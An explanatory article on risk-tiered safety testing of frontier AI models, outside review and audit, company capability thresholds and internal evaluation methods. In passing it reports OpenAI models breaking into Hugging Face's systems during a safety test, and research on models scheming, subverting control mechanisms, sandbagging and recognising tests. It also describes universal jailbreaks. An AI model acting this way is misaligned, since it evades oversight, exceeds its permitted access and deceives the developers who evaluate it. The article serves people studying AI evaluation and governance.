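# Risk-tiered testing of AI systems and independent third-party review

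## What tiered testing and outside review are

Risk-tiered testing matches the depth of an AI model's safety testing, and the strength of the protections around it, to the harm the model could do. The developer runs a quick set of checks on each new model and compares the results with capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability. This comparison places the model in a risk tier, which determines how much further testing it needs and which safeguards (refusal training, filters, account checks, security for the model's files) the developer must have ready. Third-party review is a check on this work by an organisation that the developer neither owns nor directs. The organisation examines the model, or the developer's claims about it, and reports what it finds.

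Both practices centre on frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier while its performance on broad benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. A model can leave the frontier without changing, as newer ones overtake it. They define the frontier by capability rather than by money or computing power spent because, they argue, capability bears more directly on risk. They add that people understand the most capable systems least because those systems are new.

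### Why developers do not test every model equally

In-depth tests are slow and require experts who are hard to find. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published after its first year of work, gives rough timescales. The lightest tier consists of automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff spend checking and writing up the results. If those tests turn up something worrying or surprising, specialists spend another week or two probing the model by hand. The heaviest tier can take several weeks. It involves full red-teaming, in which experts try to make the system fail or misbehave, and sometimes experiments with human participants. Even then, coverage is limited because red-teamers usually try each scenario only once.

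Materials can be expensive too. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a client who wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal said, his team would need to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid against other buyers. Some testers also told Axios that developers now give them days with a model before release, rather than the weeks they used to get.

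Tiers also make sense because the most severe harms require abilities that most models lack. A model that cannot troubleshoot a difficult laboratory procedure or find a way into a well-defended network offers a would-be attacker little more than a search engine does. The UK institute looks for capabilities that would remove a barrier malicious actors now face or create a new way to cause harm. Experts would find little by spending weeks testing a model well below that level. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies similar reasoning to outside assessment and lists a model's distance from capability thresholds among the factors that should decide the mix of assessments.

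This reasoning depends on the lighter tests being accurate. If an automated test misses a dangerous ability, nobody orders the more intensive test that would have found it. The UK institute rated its lightest tier as low in accuracy, and it treated how well results from one tier can stand in for results from the next as an open scientific question. The choice of which models to test has a similar weakness. The institute used the computing power used in training as a rough guide to capability, and conceded that this could miss other systems that pose a risk.

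### The kinds of test

Capability tests measure what a model can do. The simplest are sets of questions with automatic grading. In more demanding tests, the model acts as an agent and uses software tools to complete a task of many steps, such as finding a string of text that testers have hidden inside a target computer system. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the most out of a model through better prompts, better tools or extra training. Refusals can hide a capability, because a model that declines to answer a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it. OpenAI has therefore given some outside testers versions of its models with fewer protections, as *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains.

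Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do, which may not include everything it is able to do. Apollo Research, for example, investigates whether models try to subvert the mechanisms developers use to control them or their successors.

Safeguard tests show whether protections work when someone deliberately tries to defeat them. Uplift studies are experiments that compare two groups of people attempting a dangerous task or, more often, a harmless substitute for one. One group has the model's help, while the other uses existing tools such as internet search. These studies take too long to repeat in every field, so the UK institute uses them to learn what level of ability should cause concern, then uses faster automated tests to track models against that level.

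A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of how a model would do on the others. A model that has expert-level knowledge of virology but reliably refuses harmful requests may do very well on a safeguard test, yet it would still be dangerous if someone stole its files and trained the refusals away. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote the explainer *AI Safety Evaluations* largely because policymakers who rely on such results need to know what each method measures.

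### Who does the work

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta run extensive tests of their own. They report the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic also writes risk reports, in which it argues at length how much danger its models pose and why. Developers have mostly been free to choose whether to give outsiders access to unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies.

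METR is a nonprofit that studies how well AI systems can act on their own. It grew out of work by Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 partly because, according to TIME, she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*), and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months. Transluce, also a nonprofit, examines model behaviours such as deception and manipulation and builds tools for analysing what AI agents have done. SecureBio works on biological risk, and its test of practical virology knowledge was among the outside benchmarks for OpenAI's GPT-5. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Apollo also markets a monitoring product, Watcher, so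 research groups and vendors overlap.

Commercial assessors include Irregular, which assessed GPT-5, and the consultancy Accenture, which works with Anthropic. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for instance, how often a model introduces vulnerabilities into the software it writes.

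The UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that also test models. Governments know things about hostile states and criminal groups that private testers do not, and can use that knowledge in their tests. According to Brundage and colleagues, testing by the two institutes before release identified safety problems that developers then fixed. This is evidence that outsiders can catch problems a company's own staff miss, although it doesn't cover any problems that developers chose not to fix.

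### Testing, review and audit

Journalists and lawmakers often call all of this auditing, though most of the work falls short of what that term implies. For example, Lost Coast Outpost (2026), in *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All*, introduced evaluators as people who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them.

Testing means running the model. For example, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks before the model's release. METR received the final version, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer).

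Review means examining a developer's evidence and argument. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators used a private copy of the report and much other confidential data to assess whether Anthropic's conclusions were sound. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Sometimes review is the only practical choice. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few outside groups had the infrastructure to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise the method instead, and changed its process in response to some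 of their comments.

An audit is more demanding for everyone involved. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An auditor of a frontier developer would verify specific claims, such as how much computing power went into a training run, and would judge the company's practices as well as its models. Auditing requires deep access to confidential information and a standard to audit against, so Brundage and colleagues call for a meaningful set of standards. They would also give each audit an assurance level to show how much confidence it supports.

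In May 2024 Beth Barnes published a post clarifying METR's role, because people had begun to describe it as an auditor. She wrote that METR had never meant to claim it had audited anything, and that nobody should treat its early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as an audit. A nondisclosure agreement covered all of that work, and METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would influence release decisions, and METR's access was too limited for a proper evaluation.

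Evaluators have since gained some of what Barnes found missing. In its 2026 review, for example, METR could disclose that Anthropic had a right to redact, and whether the redactions mattered to its findings. But the rules for these reviews are still new, and developers still shape much of the reviews' timing and scope, so "third-party review" is the more accurate name for most current work.

### From GPT-4 to evaluators inside companies

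OpenAI dates its support for independent testing of early models to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, when a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested several early versions. The team could not train the model further and never saw the version that OpenAI released. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to tie stronger protections to stated levels of capability, and other developers followed. The Alignment Research Center team became the independent organisation METR that December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU recognised that governments have a part in setting risk thresholds, and leading companies made voluntary commitments to define their own. Access later widened, and METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February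 to March 2026)* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. By the autumn evaluators were starting to work inside AI companies. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that Anthropic would give a METR team employee-like access, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described pilots that OpenAI had arranged with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

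The Hugging Face breach mattered for this last change because it happened before any release. Outside testers had often seen only the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that is about to be released. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught a problem that arose so much earlier in development, and that a misaligned model might do its worst damage during internal deployment, when only the company's own staff are using it. Apollo was then preparing to become an embedded evaluator and had an interest in the conclusion, but it is still true that a test cannot prevent an incident that happened before it.

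### The order of the work, and two questions about it

In principle, a developer first sets its risk tiers and tests the model internally. It then chooses outside reviewers, decides how much they may see, and agrees terms with them. The reviewers report what they find, the developer fixes the problems or declines to, and some version of the findings reaches the public, who must judge how much to rely on them. In practice the steps overlap, and a new model checkpoint can send everyone back to an earlier step.

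Any of these steps could miss a serious flaw. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more than that. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because the testers elicited the ability poorly, or because it recognised the test and behaved differently, which is called evaluation awareness. The UK institute thought the science was too immature for independent evaluations to certify any system as safe.

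Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it offers outside evaluators deep access. The public must then trust the evaluator, and may see little of what the evaluator saw. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them.

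## Setting the risk tiers

A capability threshold starts from a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI system could contribute to a severe harm. METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each threat model, the developer works out which capability would make the harm much more likely and which safeguards should be ready by the time a model has that capability.

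### From a feared harm to a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company labels CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. Both concern weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so a poisoning that killed a few people would fall outside them. CB-2 concerns weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse.

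After naming the harm, the developer describes who would cause it and what stops them now. CB-1 covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who don't know how to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. CB-2 covers a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. That team can already do much of the work but lacks one of the world's leading specialists in developing novel weapons. Anthropic suggests there may be only hundreds of these specialists.

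The tiers depend on whether a model can supply what a group lacks. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help novices all the way to using a weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the specialist a team would otherwise have to recruit to design, test and spread a new weapon.

Companies have chosen different baselines for measuring how much a model helps. For its lower biological threshold, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's example for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI. An old, fixed baseline makes it easier to notice when small improvements add up to a dangerous ability. If a developer compared each model only with the one before it, such an ability could emerge even though no single step looked significant.

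The last step is to choose safeguards, which depend on how an attacker would get hold of the model. For CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security controls on the model's files. When Anthropic revised the security controls in May 2025, it explained that the threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, than from theft. It therefore excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. The team imagined in CB-2 is more capable of stealing a model, so Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt much stronger security at that level, roughly the fourth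 of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

Real cases may not fit these profiles neatly. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A scientist working alone may have far more knowledge than the novices in CB-1 but far less money than the team in CB-2.

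Some threat models have no human attacker. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings covers AI that people rely on heavily, that has wide access to sensitive assets, and that is capable enough of independent action and subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences later. A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

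The threshold for automated research is the most quantitative. Anthropic will count it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Suppose in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, one year brings two normal years' gain, which is 9 × 9 = 81 times, rather than 18. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

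### Three policies side by side

The table compares Anthropic's current policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the version METR used in its comparison. OpenAI has since published a second document on how its practices meet new legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

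| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (2025) |
| Risk areas | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
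| Tiers | Two thresholds for weapons and one for each of the other areas | High and Critical | "Critical Capability Levels", set separately for each area |
| What a tier triggers | CB-1: ASL-3 protections. CB-2: protections at least as strong, over more kinds of use. Misalignment: an account of capabilities, monitoring and risk in each risk report. Automated research: security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, outside review | High: safeguards before release, and security during development. Critical: safeguards during development as well, even if no release is planned | Security for the model's files and safeguards on its deployment, with conditions for halting |
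| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group that also approves the threat models | Internal governance bodies |

At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company or sit on its governing bodies. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's commitments, must also approve a decision to go ahead if the company justifies it largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

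OpenAI uses two capability tiers, of which Critical is the more severe. A High capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a Critical one could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model because the model could do harm before anyone outside the company used it. Anthropic's thresholds for misalignment and automated research are not tiered in this way, although the company concedes that earlier and more easily measured thresholds for automated research may be sensible.

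Companies also choose different risk areas. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though the company tests for them and restricts its models accordingly. Google DeepMind's policy has one for harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed mass manipulation from its critical risks in 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Under these policies, the same persuasive ability could therefore trigger safeguards at one company and none at another.

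METR's comparison shows wider variation among the other nine companies. Nine of the twelve policies, all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, had capability thresholds. All twelve provided for safeguards on deployment, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI, for example, described when they would stop a deployment but not when they would stop building a model. Just seven policies addressed eliciting a model's full capabilities.

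Companies also differed in what their thresholds measured. Meta defined its thresholds by outcomes, based on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a specific catastrophic scenario. Microsoft described four levels of risk in words, from low to critical. xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmark scores. Cohere concentrated on more everyday harms, such as malware and illegal discrimination. METR's comparison dates from December 2025 and used an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, so it is a better guide to how policies can differ than to what each company promises today.

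### What sets off a full round of tests

Developers typically promise to test before deployment, and many also test during training and afterwards. Since a full round takes weeks, they need a rule for when to run one. Early rules were based on computing power and elapsed time. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic carried out a comprehensive assessment when effective compute had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements made after training had accumulated. Effective compute measures scale, accounting for better algorithms as well as extra computing power.

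Each trigger covers a different way for a model to improve. An increase in effective compute usually produces a more capable model. But developers can also improve a model they have already trained, by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools, and a trigger based on training compute alone would miss those improvements. Neither trigger measures danger directly, and a model could in principle gain a hazardous ability well before the next assessment was due.

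Anthropic's first policy dealt with that gap by adding a buffer: its tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in scale below the threshold. On its page on the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It replaced the sixfold figure with a request for informal estimates. It also lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. One round had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques.

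Under the current policy, Anthropic compares each model with models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It publishes a full risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those already analysed. If a model is used only internally, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Anthropic judges what counts as "significantly" in each case.

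A sudden jump in test results can also move a model up a tier before any scheduled review. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that internal evaluations over the previous few days had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity by Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that these results, together with expert assessments, had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability. That conclusion was enough to prompt the announcement, and OpenAI did not need to prove that Astra had reached the top tier.

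Smaller updates can get a lighter check if a more capable model has already been through a full assessment, because a weaker model presumably has not crossed a threshold that the stronger one did not cross. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier set by the company's most capable model. Anthropic used the same reasoning in June for Claude Sonnet 5, which scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research ability.

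Relying on a stronger model's assessment to cover a weaker model saves a great deal of work, but any error in that assessment carries over. The shortcut is also less useful for assessing misalignment, because a less capable model may still behave worse. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and treated it as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic can treat a model as having a capability without proof that a novice could build a weapon with it. The company based its CB-2 decision partly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the two models differed only modestly across the biological and chemical tests. Opus 5.5 also had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below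 the higher threshold, and these limited its ability to replace scarce experts.

Anthropic nevertheless gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models. Under the policy, a model that crosses CB-2 should have protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider set of uses. Anthropic had therefore already taken much of the precaution that crossing CB-2 would have required. A mistake about whether Opus 5.5 had crossed CB-2 would matter less than if the model had only basic protections.

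The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, rested on more direct evidence. Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to complete a demanding scientific task with the model's help, involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or a rare-earths scenario. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Thirteen of the 16 bacteriophage participants and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth group said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

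Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold seems reasonable, although the time saved, taken alone, looks like a large step towards it. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. The test for CB-2 is whether a model can replace a leading specialist, whose value lies largely in knowing which ideas will work, so the low feasibility scores seem to matter more than the time saved. The estimates of time saved are also weak evidence, because they come from participants and graders imagining how the work would have gone without the model.

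Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden improvement in advance, since someone might find a way round the models' characteristic failures. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside analysis of the previous model, pointed out that the CB-2 judgement depends heavily on tests run with people. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Anthropic therefore has few quick ways to notice that a model has moved closer to the CB-2 threshold.

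### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic also sells Mythos 5.2 as Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two have the same underlying model and price. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for access through a verification programme. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page, the company developed Fable to offer capabilities of this level more widely.

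The tier describes what the underlying model can do, and it is the same for both products. The safeguards also depend on who the customer is. Anthropic added this flexibility to its policy in October 2024. Products open to everyone had to withstand intensive red-teaming, while for internal use, safety testing and trusted customers, the company could rely on a combination of access controls and monitoring. It planned to vet these customers for trustworthiness and for the benefits of their intended uses.

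Vetting replaces one risk with another, because a vetted biomedical laboratory gets answers that Fable would block, and Anthropic relies on having chosen the laboratory well and on noticing misuse. Fable's safeguards also stop harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed them so that Fable 5 blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A model's safeguards can therefore change a great deal while its tier stays the same.

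Assigning a model to the right tier does not ensure that the matching safeguards are working everywhere, even when the company believes they are. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. The disclosure shows one benefit of the policy's requirement to report departures from promised safeguards.

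### Whether the wording is too loose

Critics object that the thresholds are worded so loosely that a company can decide either way. CB-1 depends on whether a model can "significantly" help, and two careful experts could disagree about that after reading the same results. Mowshowitz described Anthropic's judgements as "vibes", saying that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the new model feels like enough of a step. He added that this usually leads to good decisions.

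OpenAI has faced a similar complaint. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, credited the company with thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together. But its author worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber. The safeguards sections generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, and the author concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

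Companies reply that exact criteria would be worse. In 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance because such tests might miss new risks or signal danger too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It replaced the pass mark with a requirement to show why a model was far enough from the threshold. Microsoft says that defining its thresholds in words gives it flexibility while the science is young.

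Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a factor of two and a factor of five, yet people still dispute whether the company has crossed it, which suggests that numbers alone would not prevent such disputes. Just before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed. But the policy's test is whether overall progress has doubled, and Anthropic specified in July 2026 that the threshold would not be met if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall rate stayed constant or slowed. If METR's figure compares Anthropic's work with what the company could do without AI, even a value of 3 would not be enough on its own to cross the threshold.

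A model that crosses this threshold is "highly capable" under the policy. Anthropic must then obtain an outside review of any risk report that covers the model and has significant redactions. The label also triggers Anthropic's promises to delay development in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

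The objection is therefore right that companies have a lot of discretion, but more precise wording would remove only part of it. The burden of proof may matter more. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out a Critical capability, so doubt led it to be cautious. A company that waited for proof that a model had crossed the threshold could use the same doubt to justify changing nothing, however precise the threshold was.

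### Whether companies move the thresholds

A more serious accusation is that companies rewrite their thresholds as their models get close to crossing them. Anthropic's 2026 revision is the best case for checking this, because the company published each version with a list of changes.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, points out that the first policy had included a promise to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic would try to advance the recommendations but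 could not commit to following them alone.

Two thresholds also changed while models were close to them. The 2025 policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. The new policy followed two weeks later, and the current version does not include the entry-level threshold. The remaining threshold concerns replacing Anthropic's entire research staff or doubling progress.

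The higher biological threshold has also changed. In 2025 a model would have crossed it by substantially helping a moderately resourced state programme, including by accelerating the programme's existing work. Anthropic revised the threshold again on 26 May 2026, and a model must now be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist to cross it. On 9 June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of this threshold (CB-2), but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That description is close to the 2025 wording, so Anthropic would have found it harder to conclude that Mythos 5 was below the threshold under the older test.

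Anthropic defends the February rewrite mainly by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. A company that no longer expects to keep a promise also has a reason to withdraw it openly, since outsiders can then stop relying on it. However, competitors may then feel freer to weaken their own promises.

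Anthropic defends the narrower changes by saying it has learned more about the threats. It wrote that it revised the biological threshold to follow the threat model of concern more closely. This is plausible because a well-funded team gains less from reading the literature faster than from a specialist's judgement. A threshold based on whether a model can substitute for a specialist may therefore identify the dangerous step better than one based on general help. Some earlier revisions also made the policy more demanding. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added the threshold for state weapons programmes that it later changed.

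The safeguards remained after the old wording was removed. Crossing the entry-level research threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic had already promised to write such reports for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and its regular risk reports now include the same information. It released Mythos 5 to the general public only as Fable 5, with extra protections in biology.

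The record supports the charge in part, though it doesn't show Anthropic's motives. The company changed the thresholds when its models were near them, and both times the new wording made them harder to cross. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but no outside body has to agree. A developer in this position could make its revisions easier to trust by reporting whether the first few models after each change would have crossed the old threshold as well as the new one.

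## Testing a model inside the company

A developer's own staff do most of the testing that places a model in a tier. Testing starts with automated screening, followed by longer tasks with tools, red-teaming by experts, experiments with human participants and tests of the safeguards. Staff then write a judgement for the people who decide on release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published in April 2025, describes in general terms how the industry body's members test for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, contains examples of most of these steps.

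### Automated screening

Screening can start before training ends. Some developers exempt training runs that use less than a set amount of computing power, unless the model specialises in a risky area, such as biological sequences. During larger runs, staff watch benchmark scores and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If these depart sharply from the pattern of earlier models, staff investigate at once and may tighten security for the rest of the run.

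When training produces a candidate for release, testers run a set of benchmarks and compare the scores with those of a model they have already assessed. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this takes days. Testing for dangerous capabilities can stop there if the new model is weaker in every area tested than one the company judged safe without special safeguards. It can also stop if the new model is about as capable as an earlier one and will have the same safeguards.

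A model that beats its predecessors may need more tests, depending on how close it is to a threshold and how well the benchmarks predict real ability. Developers tend to test doubtful cases further, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. A surprisingly low score also needs investigating, because the test may be faulty, or the model may be refusing or deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging").

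Mythos 5.1 needed more than screening. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that include images, the model scored 0.58 in Anthropic's testing, while human experts averaged 0.221. That score is too high to rule out CB-1, the lower of Anthropic's two biological thresholds, but it does not show that a novice with the model could do the laboratory work.

### Longer tasks with tools

In the next round, testers give the model software tools, a computer and a time limit. They choose tasks that represent a bottleneck, a step that currently stops most attackers.

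For one such task, Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model received RNA sequences with a measured score for each, and had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had never published the data, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a limit of a million tokens (words or parts of words), and made eight separate attempts. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology, and asked them to spend at most two to three hours on it. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of these people at both prediction and design.

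The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer virology tasks that involved planning how to obtain a pathogen. Both scores were above 0.80, the level Anthropic had marked as worth noting. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities might cross the CB-1 threshold.

Testing at this stage mostly takes machine time and the work of building a realistic environment. ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks, has 869 cases. Anthropic used two time limits, the longer of which was six hours. At that limit, attempting every case once could take up to 5,214 hours of running time, although testers can run many cases in parallel.

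If a model falls well short of experts on a real bottleneck, testers can argue that the bottleneck is still a barrier to attackers. If the model matches experts, people have to take over the assessment, because the tasks cover only part of what an attacker must do. Even a failure may understate the risk. The Frontier Model Forum warns that testers usually examine one model at a time, whereas an attacker could use one model for ideas and another for the details.

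### Drawing out what the model can do

A low score may reflect weak elicitation rather than a weak model. Refusals can lower a score, but an attacker might get past them, so developers keep versions trained to refuse little or nothing. Anthropic calls these versions "helpful-only".

These versions have their own problems. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for its red-teaming and the CB-1 tests. The snapshot still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspected that some of the model's scientific weaknesses were more pronounced in it than in the final version. The company said this modestly reduced its confidence in the results.

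The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds one time in five, a single attempt will miss the ability 80% of the time, while eight independent attempts will all fail only 17% of the time. Whether an attacker can exploit an occasional success depends on how easily they can recognise it. Someone attacking software finds out within seconds whether the attack worked and can discard the failures, but someone following a laboratory protocol may need weeks to learn that it was wrong. For laboratory work, the model's typical answer therefore matters more than its best one.

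Small changes to the set-up can also raise scores. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 out of 16 progress markers in an uninterrupted attempt. With an automatic prompt to keep trying each time it stopped early, it averaged 12.61. In a variant of the RNA task, Anthropic gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and reports on eight attempts by an older model. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so the two-hour result was not the best it could do.

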